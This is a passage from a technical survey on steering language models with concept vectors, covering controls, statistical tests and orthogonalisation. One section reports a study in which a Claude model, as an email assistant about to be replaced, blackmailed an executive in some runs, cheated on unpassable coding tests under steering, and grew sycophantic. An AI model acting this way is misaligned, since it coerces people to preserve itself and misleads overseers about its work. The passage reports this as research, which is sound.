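An intervention that garbles the text can change many scores at once, since a rater may find broken sentences sadder, angrier and more confused whatever direction caused them. The usual control is a set of random vectors of the same length. These should be applied at the same layer and strength as in the real test, because sensitivity varies. For example, Srivastav found that random vectors applied in the late layers of Llama-3.2-1B caused some drift in the output language, unlike in Qwen.

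Vectors of equal length can disrupt a model by different amounts, because later layers respond much more strongly to some directions than to others. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore added a stricter control, adjusting random directions until they changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did. It also built vectors from the same examples with shuffled labels. The real vectors moved behaviour towards the target by 0.124 on average, while the effects of all the controls stayed near zero. The paper treats the comparison as descriptive because each control used only 20 directions.

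Random vectors of matched length have a cosine near zero with b, so they cannot separate damage from overlap. For that, researchers need random vectors with the same cosine to b as the real direction. With a cosine of 0.6, these are

c = 0.6b + 0.8r

where r is a random direction of length 1 at right angles to b. Steering along c pushes the activations along b exactly as far as steering along a does. If a changes B more than nearly all such vectors do, the rest of A's direction must contribute something. If the effect of a falls within their range, overlap with b is enough to explain it.

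The result depends on how researchers draw r. *SteerCheck* (2026) compares three sources: the whole space, the eight directions in which activations vary most, and averages of the real example differences with randomly flipped signs. A draw from the whole space lies mostly along directions in which activations hardly vary, so the other two sources provide harder tests. However, *SteerCheck* warns that sign-flipped vectors can stay aligned with the direction under test. If r is close to a⊥, c is nearly the same vector as a, and the control has little power.

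### Directions that do not steer

Some concept directions have no effect on their own concept. Such a direction's row in the cross-effect matrix is usually close to zero, however near its neighbours are, and a few of these rows can create or hide a trend. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in pooled data disappears or reverses within each group.

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task such as giving a word's opposite. Nadaf extracted vectors for three tasks, using eight prompt templates for each, and tested whether a vector from one template worked on another. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine similarity between vectors and transfer accuracy had a pooled correlation of −0.572, which made it look as if more similar vectors transferred worse. The figures for each task come from Nadaf's earlier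 informal report, which the forum LessWrong rejected.

| Task | Accuracy on the vector's own template | Correlation between cosine and transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Give the opposite | 0.573 | −0.152 |
| Capitalise | 0.000 | −0.099 |
| Reverse the sentiment | 0.021 | +0.253 |
| All three pooled | | −0.572 |

The vectors for capitalisation and sentiment reversal barely worked but were very similar across templates, which Nadaf attributes to leftover formatting. The vectors for opposites worked and were less similar. The pooled trend only reflects the difference between these two groups.

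Across 12 tasks and six models in the later paper, the pooled correlation ranged from −0.20 to +0.13. Task identity explained 40% to 58% of the variation in transfer accuracy, and cosine similarity added at most 1.1 percentage points. Nadaf compared vectors for the same task, so these results do not settle whether different concepts share effects.

Researchers should therefore check the diagonal before computing any correlation, and the threshold matters. Nadaf's paper includes a task if its vectors reach an accuracy of 0.10, whereas the informal report had recommended 0.50. The paper then counts a pair as a mismatch if cosine is above 0.80 and transfer accuracy is below 0.40. In the base Llama model, three tasks reach only about 0.36 on their own templates, so many of their pairs would count as mismatches even if transfer were perfect.

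A direction that works on average may still be unreliable. Braun and colleagues steered Llama-2-7B-Chat towards 36 behaviours in multiple-choice questions and found that about a third of the answers moved the wrong way. The share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. Two properties of the training activations predicted which behaviours steered well. One was how closely the differences between individual pairs of examples agreed in direction with the steering vector. The other was how well examples with and without the behaviour separated along that vector, measured as

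d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²)/2)

Here m₊ and m₋ are the two groups' mean projections on the steering vector, and s₊² and s₋² are the variances of those projections. Researchers can compute both measures before steering and use them to compare concepts of similar reliability. The evidence comes from one model and only multiple-choice questions, and it concerns agreement within a behaviour rather than closeness between behaviours.

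Another safeguard is to correlate closeness with change within each row, then average the correlations across rows. This way, a direction that has no effect adds noise but cannot skew the overall trend.

### Pairs that share a concept

Six concepts give 30 ordered pairs but only six independent units. A poor direction for sadness makes all five off-diagonal entries in its row too low, and an overly sensitive measure of anger makes all five in its column too high. An ordinary significance test treats the 30 pairs as independent, so any correlation above about 0.36 counts as significant at the 5% level. With more pairs, the test can overstate significance even further. Nadaf's paper reports a p-value of 3 × 10⁻⁵¹ for a correlation of only 0.13, although all the vectors come from 96 templates.

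The Mantel permutation test shuffles concepts instead of pairs. It first computes the correlation between the cross-effect matrix and the matrix of cosines. It then relabels the concepts in one matrix, moving each concept's row and column together, and recomputes the correlation. This keeps the dependence within each matrix and breaks only the match between the two. Six concepts allow 6! = 720 labellings, including the original. The p-value is the share of labellings with a correlation at least as high as the original one, so it cannot fall below 1/720, or about 0.0014.

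Even this test has little power when the concepts form groups. Suppose three concepts are pleasant, three are unpleasant, and both matrices reflect only that split. Any relabelling that keeps the groups together, or swaps them as a whole, gives the same correlation as the original. Of the 720 possible relabellings, 72 (3! × 3! × 2) do this, so the p-value is 0.10 even though the matrices match perfectly. With two groups of four it falls to 0.03, but a significant result may still show only that pleasant and unpleasant concepts differ. To test for finer structure, researchers can shuffle the labels only within each group. With two groups of three, that leaves 36 labellings and a smallest possible p-value of 0.028.

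### Measures that confuse neighbours

The matrix also depends on how researchers score each concept, and neighbouring concepts are the easiest to mix up. A probe trained on angry and neutral text may detect unpleasantness in general. A language model used as a judge may score a sad reply as partly angry. When the steered model answers questions about its own mood, steering may simply make it choose "Yes" or high numbers more often. Researchers can test for this by reversing the scale, or avoid it by switching steering off before a separate judge rates the text.

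Texts with known emotions show how much a measure confuses two concepts. Suppose a judge gives purely sad texts a sadness score of 1 and an anger score of 0.3, and the reverse for purely angry texts. Steering that adds 0.5 of sadness and no anger will then appear to raise anger by 0.15. If the scores combine linearly,

measured changes = true changes × K, where K = [1, 0.3; 0.3, 1]

and multiplying by the inverse of K recovers the true changes, 0.5 and 0. The correction becomes unstable for close neighbours. If the 0.3s were 0.95s, an error of 0.01 in the measured anger score would become an error of 0.10 after correction.

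Probes need to be compared with a baseline for guessing. Nadaf trained probes to find an object's colour and counted a prediction as correct if the right colour was among the probe's top ten. The probes were correct 82% to 88% of the time, but probes trained on shuffled labels did at least as well because there are so few common colours. When testing neighbouring concepts such as anger and sadness, including sad texts among the anger probe's negative examples makes it harder for the probe to succeed by detecting unpleasantness alone.

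A judge model's ratings need to be compared with people's. Ghandeharioun and colleagues made this comparison for a judge that decided whether a reply refused a harmful request. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.415 among human raters and 0.378 with the judge included. The judge therefore agreed with the raters nearly as well as another person would have, but the raters often disagreed with each other. Distinguishing sadness from anger may be harder than recognising a refusal.

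A measure can also miss an effect. In the base Llama model, Nadaf's vectors for naming capital cities reached an accuracy of 0.88. But when Nadaf passed the steered activations at each layer directly to the model's output stage, the right answer was among the top ten tokens at most 7.8% of the time. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, since accuracy counts a right answer anywhere in five generated tokens and the layer reading covers only the next token. A study that measured cross-effects only with layer readings could record zero for an intervention that clearly changes the text.

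## Steering one concept and measuring the others

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) carried out most of this design on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They chose three sets of six concepts: emotions (happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust), story genres such as adventure, and an arbitrary set that includes animals and magic. The arbitrary set was a comparison, because its concepts should have little structure in common.

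The model read simple synthetic stories, and after each sentence it rated how well each concept applied, from 0 to 10. Instead of taking the one number that the model would print, Bigelow and colleagues averaged over its probabilities for all eleven:

rating = (0·p(0) + 1·p(1) + … + 10·p(10)) / 10

The result lies between 0 and 1 and reflects even small shifts. In one story, a boy falls down a hole, finds a group of trapped creatures and frees them. The happiness rating drops when he falls, and the sadness rating rises when he finds the creatures. When he frees them, happiness rises and sadness drops.

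To measure closeness, they used the six ratings at each point in a story as coordinates. They took the 1,000 sentences with the highest ratings for each concept and reduced their coordinates to two dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. Two concepts are close if their centroids, the average positions of their top sentences, are close. They made a second map in the same way from the model's activations, recorded while it processed the stories without any question about emotions or genres.

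Steering towards sadness raised the anger rating and lowered the happiness rating. Closeness on the ratings map correlated with cross-effects (the effects of steering one concept on the ratings of others) at 0.65 for emotions and 0.42 for genres, but it did not predict them in the arbitrary set.

The emotions formed two clusters, one with happiness and surprise and the other with the four unpleasant emotions. Steering mainly affected concepts in the target's own cluster, and its average effect on concepts outside that cluster was close to zero. In Kuli's speech model, Moshi, the angry direction was close to the happy one, and steering towards angry raised the happy score. In each model, steering affected concepts that were close to the target in that model, which suggests that cross-effects don't depend only on what the words mean to people. The comparison is loose because Kuli scored speech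 with a classifier, which may confuse two lively tones of voice, while Bigelow and colleagues had the steered model rate the stories itself.

Happiness ratings fell under sadness steering, so the results can't be explained entirely by steering making the model give higher numbers when it rates its own reading. The fall also makes general damage to the model a less likely explanation, although the study did not use random vectors as a control.

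### Testing the correlation

The sign of the result needs checking. The paper's text describes 0.65 and 0.42 as correlations with distance, but the plot's caption calls the predictor similarity. A positive correlation with distance would mean that sadness steering tends to raise happiness more than it raises anger, the opposite of what happened. The numbers make sense only if they are correlations with similarity, or correlations with distance that are missing a minus sign.

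The p-value for genres, 0.01, suggests that the correlation includes the diagonal of the matrix. For a correlation of 0.42, an ordinary two-sided test gives 0.01 with all 36 entries and 0.02 with the 30 off-diagonal ones. A one-sided test on the 30 entries would also give 0.01, so the diagonal may have been excluded. If it was included, it could account for much of the correlation. Even if distance had no effect on how much steering one concept moved the others, the six diagonal entries alone could create a correlation of about 0.38. This would happen if steering moved its target two standard deviations more than it moved the other concepts, and the distances between different concepts had a standard deviation of half their mean.

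The diagonal might also explain part of the contrast with the arbitrary set. In that set, steering moved the target less and the other concepts more, so the diagonal would have stood out less. The contrast between genres and the arbitrary set is also weak. Even if the arbitrary correlation were zero, a standard test that treated the 30 pairs as independent would not distinguish it from the 0.42 for genres at the 5% level, though it would distinguish it from the 0.65 for emotions.

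The pairs are not independent, and the two emotion clusters limit what even a permutation test can establish. Of the 720 ways to relabel six emotions, 48 keep the group of two and the group of four intact. If the cross-effects reflected only that split, the p-value could not fall below 48/720, or 0.067. A test that shuffled labels only within the groups could give a p-value as low as 1/48, or about 0.02. Bigelow and colleagues report neither test.

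A more basic limit is that these correlations use the model's ratings to measure both closeness and cross-effects. Suppose the model answers "How angry is this story?" partly by judging how unpleasant the story is, and does the same for sadness. The two ratings will then rise and fall together in ordinary stories, which puts anger and sadness close together on the map, and they will also rise together under steering. The correlation between closeness and cross-effects could therefore come from how the model answers the rating questions, whatever the directions inside the network look like.

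Distances on the activations map correlate with distances on the ratings map, at 0.92 for emotions, 0.89 for genres and 0.71 for the arbitrary set. These correlations do not establish how well the activations map would predict cross-effects. If all the correlations cover the same pairs, the figures allow a correlation between activation distance and cross-effects anywhere from 0.30 to 0.90 for emotions and from −0.04 to 0.79 for genres. Distances between the emotions in human ratings of valence and arousal from 1977 also correlate with the ratings map, at 0.93, so a table of human judgements might predict the cross-effects about as well as anything in the model.

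Both maps also show a different kind of closeness from the one in the theory. A centroid on a two-dimensional map summarises where a concept's strongest examples lie, while the theory compares the vectors that researchers add. The most direct test would be to correlate the cosine between each pair of steering vectors with the effect that steering one concept has on the other. This would need no new runs of the model.

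### Two kinds of steering vector

Bigelow and colleagues steered with two kinds of vector, the weights of linear probes and difference-in-means vectors. Adding a probe vector at a single layer did not change the ratings. Probes at successive layers detected the change in activations at the steered layer, but it disappeared a few layers later. Adding probe vectors across about seven layers did affect the output. Difference-in-means vectors affected the output when added at a single layer.

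They explain this by suggesting that later layers correct for a push at one layer. The probe reading at the steered layer rises automatically, so the increase proves little. Later layers may instead hardly respond to the probe direction. The push would then remain in the residual stream, but probes fitted to later layers could point in other directions and miss it. Emneby and colleagues' birth-year probe, which decoded well and steered badly, is an example of a direction that a model barely uses.

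Steering at several layers also makes it harder to relate closeness to the cross-effect. Each layer has its own probes for sadness and anger, and the angle between the two probes can differ from layer to layer. The cross-effect results from steering at all of these layers together, so no single cosine corresponds to it.

Difference-in-means vectors changed the unintended concepts less than probe vectors did, but their largest effect on the target was also smaller. The smaller side effects therefore don't by themselves show that difference-in-means vectors are more selective. If one method raises sadness, the target, by 0.4 and anger by 0.2, and another raises sadness by 0.2 and anger by 0.1, anger rises half as much as sadness in both cases. A fair comparison would adjust the steering strengths until both methods changed the target equally, then compare the changes in the other concepts.

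### How steering strength changes the spill

An off-target concept can become more likely under weak steering and less likely under strong steering. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) shows why in a simplified model of language. Every word belongs to exactly one concept, every context contains words from only one concept, and a word is more likely after a context from its own concept. The language model has learned these probabilities perfectly. The steering vector is a difference-in-means vector, built from positive contexts that contain the target concept and negative contexts that do not.

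Under these assumptions, steering with strength α rescales the probability of each word z:

p_α(z) ∝ p(z) · e^(αM(z))

Here M(z) is the average log-probability of z after the positive contexts minus its average log-probability after the negative ones. A word gains probability as long as its M is above the current average over all words. As steering shifts probability towards words with a high M, that average rises above the M of one word after another, and those words stop gaining probability.

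Suppose the three concepts are lower-case, upper-case and Greek letters, and the next letter belongs to the context's own concept 80% of the time and to each of the others 10% of the time. The positive contexts are lower-case and the negative ones upper-case. Steering an upper-case context then gives these probabilities:

| Strength α | Lower-case (target) | Upper-case | Greek |
|---|---|---|---|
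| 0 | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 42.5% | 42.5% | 15% |
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 98.3% | 0.2% | 1.5% |

Greek letters are equally likely after positive and negative contexts, so their M is zero and the vector does not favour or suppress them. Their share still changes as α increases, because the probabilities have to add up to one. It rises by half, returns to its starting value and then falls towards zero. A researcher would therefore report a positive cross-effect on Greek at α = 0.5, none at α = 1 and a negative one at α = 2.

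The choice of negative contexts matters too. If half of them were Greek, M for Greek letters would be negative, and at α = 0.5 their share would fall from 10% to about 7% instead of rising. In this theory, an off-target concept's movement depends on how it is distributed across the examples and on the steering strength.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probability of a word outside the target concept always peaks at a lower steering strength than that of a word within it. If all of a concept's words have the lowest values of M, the concept's probability falls steadily from the start. For a concept with only intermediate values, such as Greek in the table, they write that the probability returns to its unsteered value, but under their theorem it falls to zero, as it does here.

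They also note a disagreement with Park and colleagues, whose theory leaves off-target concepts unchanged. Much of the disagreement comes from using different measures. Park and colleagues measure the odds between two words, such as "King" and "king", which stay the same if both words have the same M. The total probability of the two words can still fall because "queen" becomes more likely. A cross-effect matrix built from odds within pairs can therefore contain zeros where one built from total probabilities does not.

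The theory cannot establish whether steering a concept affects close concepts more than distant ones, because its concepts differ only in which contexts they follow. Taimeskhanov and colleagues expect steering to change concepts entangled with the target and leave concepts nearly orthogonal to the steering vector unchanged. Their main experiments cover 11 models and 12 concepts, including joy, evil and depression, but the judge model checks each reply only for the target concept. The target's presence mostly follows the predicted S-shaped curve as steering strength increases. Some curves end early because the model starts to produce punctuation.

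They also derive a result for real transformers. These models normalise the final activations before computing the logits, so as the push grows, the logits approach those the steering vector would produce alone, whatever the prompt. Two nearly identical vectors will then usually produce similar logits, even if the layers in between would respond quite differently to small pushes along them. Effect similarity at extreme strengths therefore mostly reflects how similar the vectors are. Measuring the matrix at several strengths, starting with small ones, would show whether the layers in between also respond to the vectors similarly.

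### Emotion vectors in Claude

The most detailed set of emotion vectors comes from Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) and covers 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. To build each vector, the researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who feels the emotion, without using the word for it. They averaged the model's activations over these stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed the directions along which activations vary most in emotionally neutral dialogues.

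Fear and anxiety were close together, as were joy and excitement, while joy and sadness had a negative cosine. This pattern is partly due to the baseline, because subtracting the average across emotions removes what they have in common and puts pleasant and unpleasant emotions on opposite sides of zero. Kuli's study used neutral text as the baseline, which leaves in any shared emotional component and makes every pair look closer. Cosines from the two studies are therefore not on the same scale.

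To fill a cross-effect matrix, Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model "How does he feel?", began its answer with "He feels", steered with one emotion at a time and recorded how the log-probability of each emotion word changed. The matching word reliably became more likely, and the other words became less likely on average.

This looks like the opposite of the spill in Llama, but the two measures differ. Only one emotion word can fill the position in the sentence, so a large gain for "angry" leaves less probability for "furious" even if steering raises the logits of both. In Llama, a story can be rated high on sadness and anger at once. The average over all other words also combines close neighbours with opposites. Sofroniew and colleagues do not compare the entries with the cosines between the vectors, which would show whether close neighbours fell less than other words.

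The sample continuations hint that steering toward one emotion also strengthens nearby ones. With the loving vector, the model described someone feeling "happy and proud", and with the inspired vector, "excited and energized". With the angry vector, it mentioned rage and fury as well as anger. These are single examples, so they can only suggest what to test.

The tokens that each vector directly promotes give a rough idea of how similar the vectors' effects are. Sofroniew and colleagues multiplied 12 of the vectors by the model's output matrix, which skips the later layers, and listed the five tokens that each vector raised most and the five it lowered most. The lists of raised tokens share only one entry, "trem" (presumably the start of "trembling"), which appears for both afraid and nervous. Opposites are more clearly related, since "excited" and "excitement" are among the tokens that the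 happy vector raises most and the sad vector lowers most. But five tokens are a tiny part of the vocabulary, so two vectors could have very similar effects overall without sharing any of their top five.

### Similar scores, different behaviour

Sofroniew and colleagues also measured how emotion steering affects complex behaviour. In one test, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns that another system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Steering strengths here are fractions of the typical length of the activations.

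| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards desperate, 0.05 | 72% |
| Away from calm, 0.05 | 66% |
| Away from desperate, 0.05 | 0% |
| Towards calm, 0.05 | 0% |

By this score, moving away from calm is almost the same as moving towards desperate. On coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, both made the model cheat more often, at rates of about 65% to 70% at a strength of 0.1. But they produced different text. In an example from the coding task, the model cheated in calm, ordinary prose when steered towards desperate, but wrote in capitals and interrupted itself when steered away from calm. Effect similarity would be nearly perfect if measured on the cheating rate alone, but probably much lower if measured on logits.

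Steering towards opposite emotions can also change a score in the same direction, as when steering towards happy and towards sad both reduced blackmail. The two vectors are not exact opposites, so small pushes along them need not have opposite effects, and the components they share may matter more here than valence does. The pushes may also be too large for their effects to be roughly linear, or almost any push may disrupt the planning that blackmail requires. Steering with random vectors of the same length would test the last explanation.

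Results for the angry vector give some support to the idea that strong steering disrupts planning. Blackmail peaked at a steering strength of about 0.025 and then declined. At 0.1, the model sometimes exposed the affair to the whole company, which ended its leverage but would count as an improvement on a blackmail score.

Other behaviours follow valence more closely. Steering towards happy, loving or calm made the model more sycophantic, so that it agreed with users' implausible claims. Steering away from these emotions, or towards desperate, angry or afraid, made it harsher. Steering towards those last three had mixed effects on sycophancy, depending on the steering strength.

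The broadest comparison uses the model's preferences among 64 activities. Sofroniew and colleagues computed an Elo score for each activity from the model's choices between pairs of options. For each emotion, they measured how closely the activation along its vector tracked these scores. They then steered with 35 of the vectors while the model read some of the activities. The blissful vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the hostile vector lowered them by 303. Across the 35 emotions, the correlation between the tracking measure and the steering effect was 0.85.

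Recorded activations predicted the direction and size of steering's effects on preferences well. Close vectors give similar readings on the same text, so close emotions should shift preferences in similar ways. But preference is a single number, and a vector that carried only valence could produce the same pattern. The result is not evidence that neighbours such as sad and afraid have similar effects on anything else.

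### Replacing one colour with another

Models that answer questions about images allow a more concrete test, because a colour or shape in a picture is easier to verify than a mood. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, studied three open ones: Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They averaged activations over synthetic images of each colour and subtracted the overall average. They then replaced colour A with colour B by editing the activations at every position in the image. If a and b are the two concept directions, both of length 1, the edit is

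h′ = h − (a·h)a + (a·h)b

Each edit removes the component along the original colour's direction and adds an equal amount along the new colour's direction. The test used 60 photographs of real objects and 300 edits, ten for each ordered pair of six colours. An edit succeeded if the model changed its answer from the original colour to the new one. Success rates were 84.7% in Qwen, 88.4% in InternVL and 95.7% in Gemma. With directions from plain probes, the rates were only 3.7% in both Qwen and Gemma, and 61.1% in InternVL.

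A second experiment used drawings with several objects and directions for whole combinations, such as "red square". An edit succeeded if the model reported the new object, stopped reporting the old one and gave an unchanged answer about a third object. Edits with the averaged vectors succeeded in 78.1% of cases in Qwen, 75.3% in Gemma and 35.9% in InternVL. The third condition checks for cross-effects, but the score combines it with the other two, so a failure can mean that the model still reported the old object, didn't report the new one or changed its answer about the third.

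Savietto and colleagues do not report success by how close the two concepts are, and such a breakdown would be hard to interpret. If the cosine between a and b is c, the projections after the edit are

a·h′ = c(a·h)

b·h′ = b·h + (1 − c)(a·h)

When the two directions are orthogonal, the edit removes A's projection completely and adds the same amount to B's. When their cosine is 0.6, 60% of A's projection remains, and B's increases by only 40% of A's original projection. The edit is therefore weaker for close pairs, so it might fail more often on them even if later layers treated close and distant pairs the same way. Setting both projections to chosen values would remove this difference.

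The study does link closeness between object vectors to confusion, but without an intervention. The models looked at images with 2 to 40 coloured shapes and answered whether a target, such as a purple heart, was present. For each image, Savietto and colleagues found the other object whose vector had the highest cosine with the target's. They then grouped the images by this cosine and computed each group's accuracy. The correlation between cosine and accuracy was −0.90 to −0.97 when the target was present and −0.69 to −0.88 when it was absent. The models therefore missed the target or falsely reported it more often when the image contained an object with a vector close to the target's.

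Averaging within groups removes most of the noise, so these correlations look stronger than they would across single images. Crowded images are also more likely to contain a close neighbour by chance, and they may be harder for other reasons. Objects with close vectors usually look alike, since the cosines depend mainly on whether two objects share a colour or a shape. The vectors may therefore add little to the fact that a purple star is easy to mistake for a purple heart.

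A second task compared the models' colour vectors with visible similarity. The models saw 4 to 12 coloured squares and chose the one most like a given colour. Savietto and colleagues measured confidence by how far the logit of the chosen answer stood above the others. Cosines between the colour vectors predicted this confidence with correlations of 0.78 to 0.84, compared with 0.60 to 0.66 for distance on a standard colour wheel. Both measures predicted which square the model would choose about 70% of the time. Closeness inside the model therefore carries information about its uncertainty that the colour wheel lacks. To test whether this closeness causes the uncertainty, researchers would have to move one colour's representation away from its neighbour and see whether the model became more confident.

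## Removing a concept, or its overlap with a neighbour

If the overlap between two concept directions causes their cross-effect, making the directions orthogonal should remove it. Some researchers have tested this by adjusting vectors taken from a trained network, and others by retraining the network so that its features overlap less. Others have removed one concept from the activations and measured the effect on the remaining concepts.

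### Orthogonal directions for faces

The first design predates most work on steering language models. A generative adversarial network (GAN) turns a random vector z into a picture. In *InterFaceGAN*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) studied five attributes in GANs that produce faces: pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. They generated 500,000 faces and scored them with a classifier trained on CelebA, a set of labelled celebrity photographs. For each attribute, they looked for a flat boundary between the random vectors that produce faces with the attribute and those that produce faces without it. The attribute's direction, n, is at right angles to this boundary, and adding a multiple of n to z edits the face.

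Their analysis assumes that each score is proportional to a projection:

score for attribute i = λᵢ(nᵢ·z)

Because the entries of z are independent and have equal variance, the correlation between the scores for attributes i and j across random faces is nᵢ·nⱼ, the cosine between their directions. Moving z by α along nᵢ changes the score for j by λⱼα(nᵢ·nⱼ). In this model, the cosine determines both how strongly two attributes are correlated and how much editing one changes the other.

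Shen and colleagues compared the overlap between directions with the distribution of attributes in the training photographs, and they scored faces before and after editing. To edit one attribute without changing another, they subtracted from the first attribute's direction its projection onto the second's, as in the a⊥ test described earlier. To keep several attributes unchanged, they subtracted the projection onto the space spanned by all of those attributes' directions. They report that the adjusted directions gave more precise control. Part of the cross-effect seen before this adjustment may have come from the classifier, which learned from photographs in which the attributes occur together.

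The link between cosine and correlation depends on z having no structure of its own. Activations in the middle of a language model vary much more in some directions than in others. If their covariance is Σ, the correlation between the projections on a and b is

aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

Steering along direction a still moves the projection on direction b in proportion to the ordinary cosine between the two. Two concepts can therefore be correlated across texts even though their directions are orthogonal.

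### Overlap that comes from the data

Directions can also overlap because of the examples used to find them. Suppose a network stores neckties along u₁ and beards along u₂, two orthogonal directions of length 1. Each attribute appears in half of the photographs, and the correlation between them is 0.5. Up to scale, the difference-in-means vectors are then

necktie = u₁ + 0.5u₂ and beard = u₂ + 0.5u₁

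The necktie and beard vectors have a cosine of 0.8, although the network keeps the two attributes completely separate. Steering with the necktie vector also adds some beard because that vector has a beard component.

Subtracting the necktie vector's overlap with the beard vector overcorrects. The result points along u₁ − 0.5u₂, so steering with it removes half a unit of beard for each unit of necktie it adds. The adjusted vector is orthogonal to the beard vector, but the beard vector was itself wrong. Moving the two vectors apart by equal amounts until they are orthogonal puts them exactly at u₁ and u₂. In a network that stores the two attributes along overlapping directions, this symmetric adjustment would move both vectors away from the correct directions.

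Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, adjusted all their vectors together. They worked with image classifiers and 40 attributes in CelebA, and with synthetic birds whose beak type predicted their tail type 70% of the time. Their starting vectors were equivalent to difference-in-means vectors. They then minimised

fit to the activations + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²

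where the rows of C are the concept vectors and I is the identity matrix. The second term is zero when all the vectors have length 1 and are orthogonal.

Within 300 rounds of training, the vectors were almost completely orthogonal, and on average they detected their concepts nearly as well as before. Detection improved for some concepts and declined for others; in one classifier, it improved most for "pale skin" and declined most for "young". With a very large α, detection became much worse, because making the vectors orthogonal had turned them away from their concepts.

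To test steering, Erogullari and colleagues added the necktie vector inside a model that encodes and regenerates faces. In the examples they show, the original vector also added a moustache and glasses, while the orthogonal one added only the necktie. They did not score a larger sample of edited faces.

To test removal, they trained a classifier to recognise blond hair in photographs, after adding a printed timestamp to 40% of the blond images and 0.5% of the others. They also added a white box to half of the images with a timestamp and to 10% of those without one. The classifier came to rely on the timestamp, so it did poorly when every test image had one.

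Subtracting the original timestamp vector from the activations helped slightly on those images but clearly reduced accuracy on clean ones. With the orthogonalised vector, the classifier did well on both. This is good evidence that removing overlap can reduce side effects, since a vector that merely had a weaker effect would not have handled the timestamps better. It does not measure damage to the box concept, because the clean images contained no boxes. Timestamps were 80 times as common on blond images, so the original vector must have contained some of the evidence for blond hair. Removing that evidence probably caused the accuracy loss.

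A mixed vector can also be split into components that need not be orthogonal. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) match each activation from texts containing the target concept to the most similar activation from texts without it. They train a small SAE on the differences, and its decoder directions are candidate components of the usual difference-in-means vector. They report that the components have distinguishable steering effects, and that removing chosen ones from the full vector changes behaviour in a targeted way. Some of the distinctness comes from selection, because judge models voted on which components to keep and were told to drop near-duplicates.

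### Training features to overlap less

Adjusting a vector changes only the researcher's intervention, whereas the network goes on using the same representations. To change the representations too, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, retrained part of the network. They took an SAE with 65,536 features for the middle of Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, and fine-tuned it on maths problems with the extra penalty

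λ × sum over all pairs of (dⱼ·dₖ)²

They then froze the decoder, placed the SAE inside the model so that all information had to pass through it, and fine-tuned the model around it. They did this with no penalty and with three values of λ. Overlap between features fell steadily as λ rose.

Miller and colleagues tried to swap first names in answers to 30 maths problems. They found 12 features for men's names, then turned off the feature for the original name wherever it was active and turned on one of the others. Testing all 11 replacements for each of the 12 names in every problem gave 3,960 cases. The original name almost always disappeared. The intended name appeared in 62.2% of answers without the penalty and 74.9% with the strictest penalty.

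That gain is an effect on the target concept. Two other measures come closer to measuring cross-effects. One is the share of the unedited answer that reappears in the same order in the edited one. The other is the distance between the sets of SAE features the model uses in the two answers, weighted by how often it uses them.

| Penalty λ | Text kept (higher is better) | Change in features used (lower is better) |
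|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.773 | 0.214 |

Both measures get worse with the two milder penalties, and the strictest one improves on no penalty by only about 0.01. If overlap alone determined the side effects, both should improve from row to row. When the researchers swapped places and animals, the features used also changed less under the strictest penalty. But each row comes from a separately fine-tuned model, and the reported uncertainty covers the choice of examples, not variation between training runs. Joshi and colleagues cite the regulariser as having reduced interference between features, but these two measures support that only at its strictest setting. They also list as an open question whether overlap between features can predict when interventions fail to combine.

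The model solved the problems equally well under all four settings. This is a weak test of side effects because, as Miller and colleagues note, the name doesn't affect the arithmetic. One swap shows how much a feature's effect depends on context. When they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one that responds to aquariums, the model wrote about "Aquaman" and still reached the right answer.

The theoretical argument for the penalty assumes that the model reads each feature along its own decoder direction, so overlap is interference by definition. No penalty could make all the features orthogonal, because with 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions, the typical cosine cannot fall below about 0.02, the same as for random directions. If one feature moves by 1, the squared shifts in the projections on all the others add up to at least 27 on average. But this SAE uses only 20 features at a time,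 and at the minimum overlap, the squared shifts for the other 19 add up to 0.008.

Overlap between features that are active together may therefore matter far more than the average overlap. In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) propose a measure called effective interference, which combines the angle between two features with how they are used. It distinguishes frequent weak interactions from rare strong ones, and helpful overlap from harmful overlap. In their experiments, SAEs with constrained architectures selectively reduced overlap among features that are active together. The penalty used by Miller and colleagues applies equally to every pair of features, including pairs that are never active together.

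### Linear erasure

Unlike directional ablation, linear erasure is defined by its result. After erasure, no linear probe can detect the concept better than a probe that always gives the same answer. For a yes-or-no concept, this requires the average activation to be the same with and without the concept. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, achieves this in four steps with the smallest possible change to the activations, measured by average squared distance.

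1. Compute the mean μ and covariance Σ of the activations, and the difference-in-means vector v for the concept.
2. Whiten the activations by subtracting μ and multiplying by Σ^(−1/2). They now vary equally in all directions, and v has become Σ^(−1/2)v.
3. Remove the component along this whitened vector.
4. Undo the whitening and add μ back.

Together, these steps give

h′ = h − v · [vᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [vᵀΣ⁻¹v]

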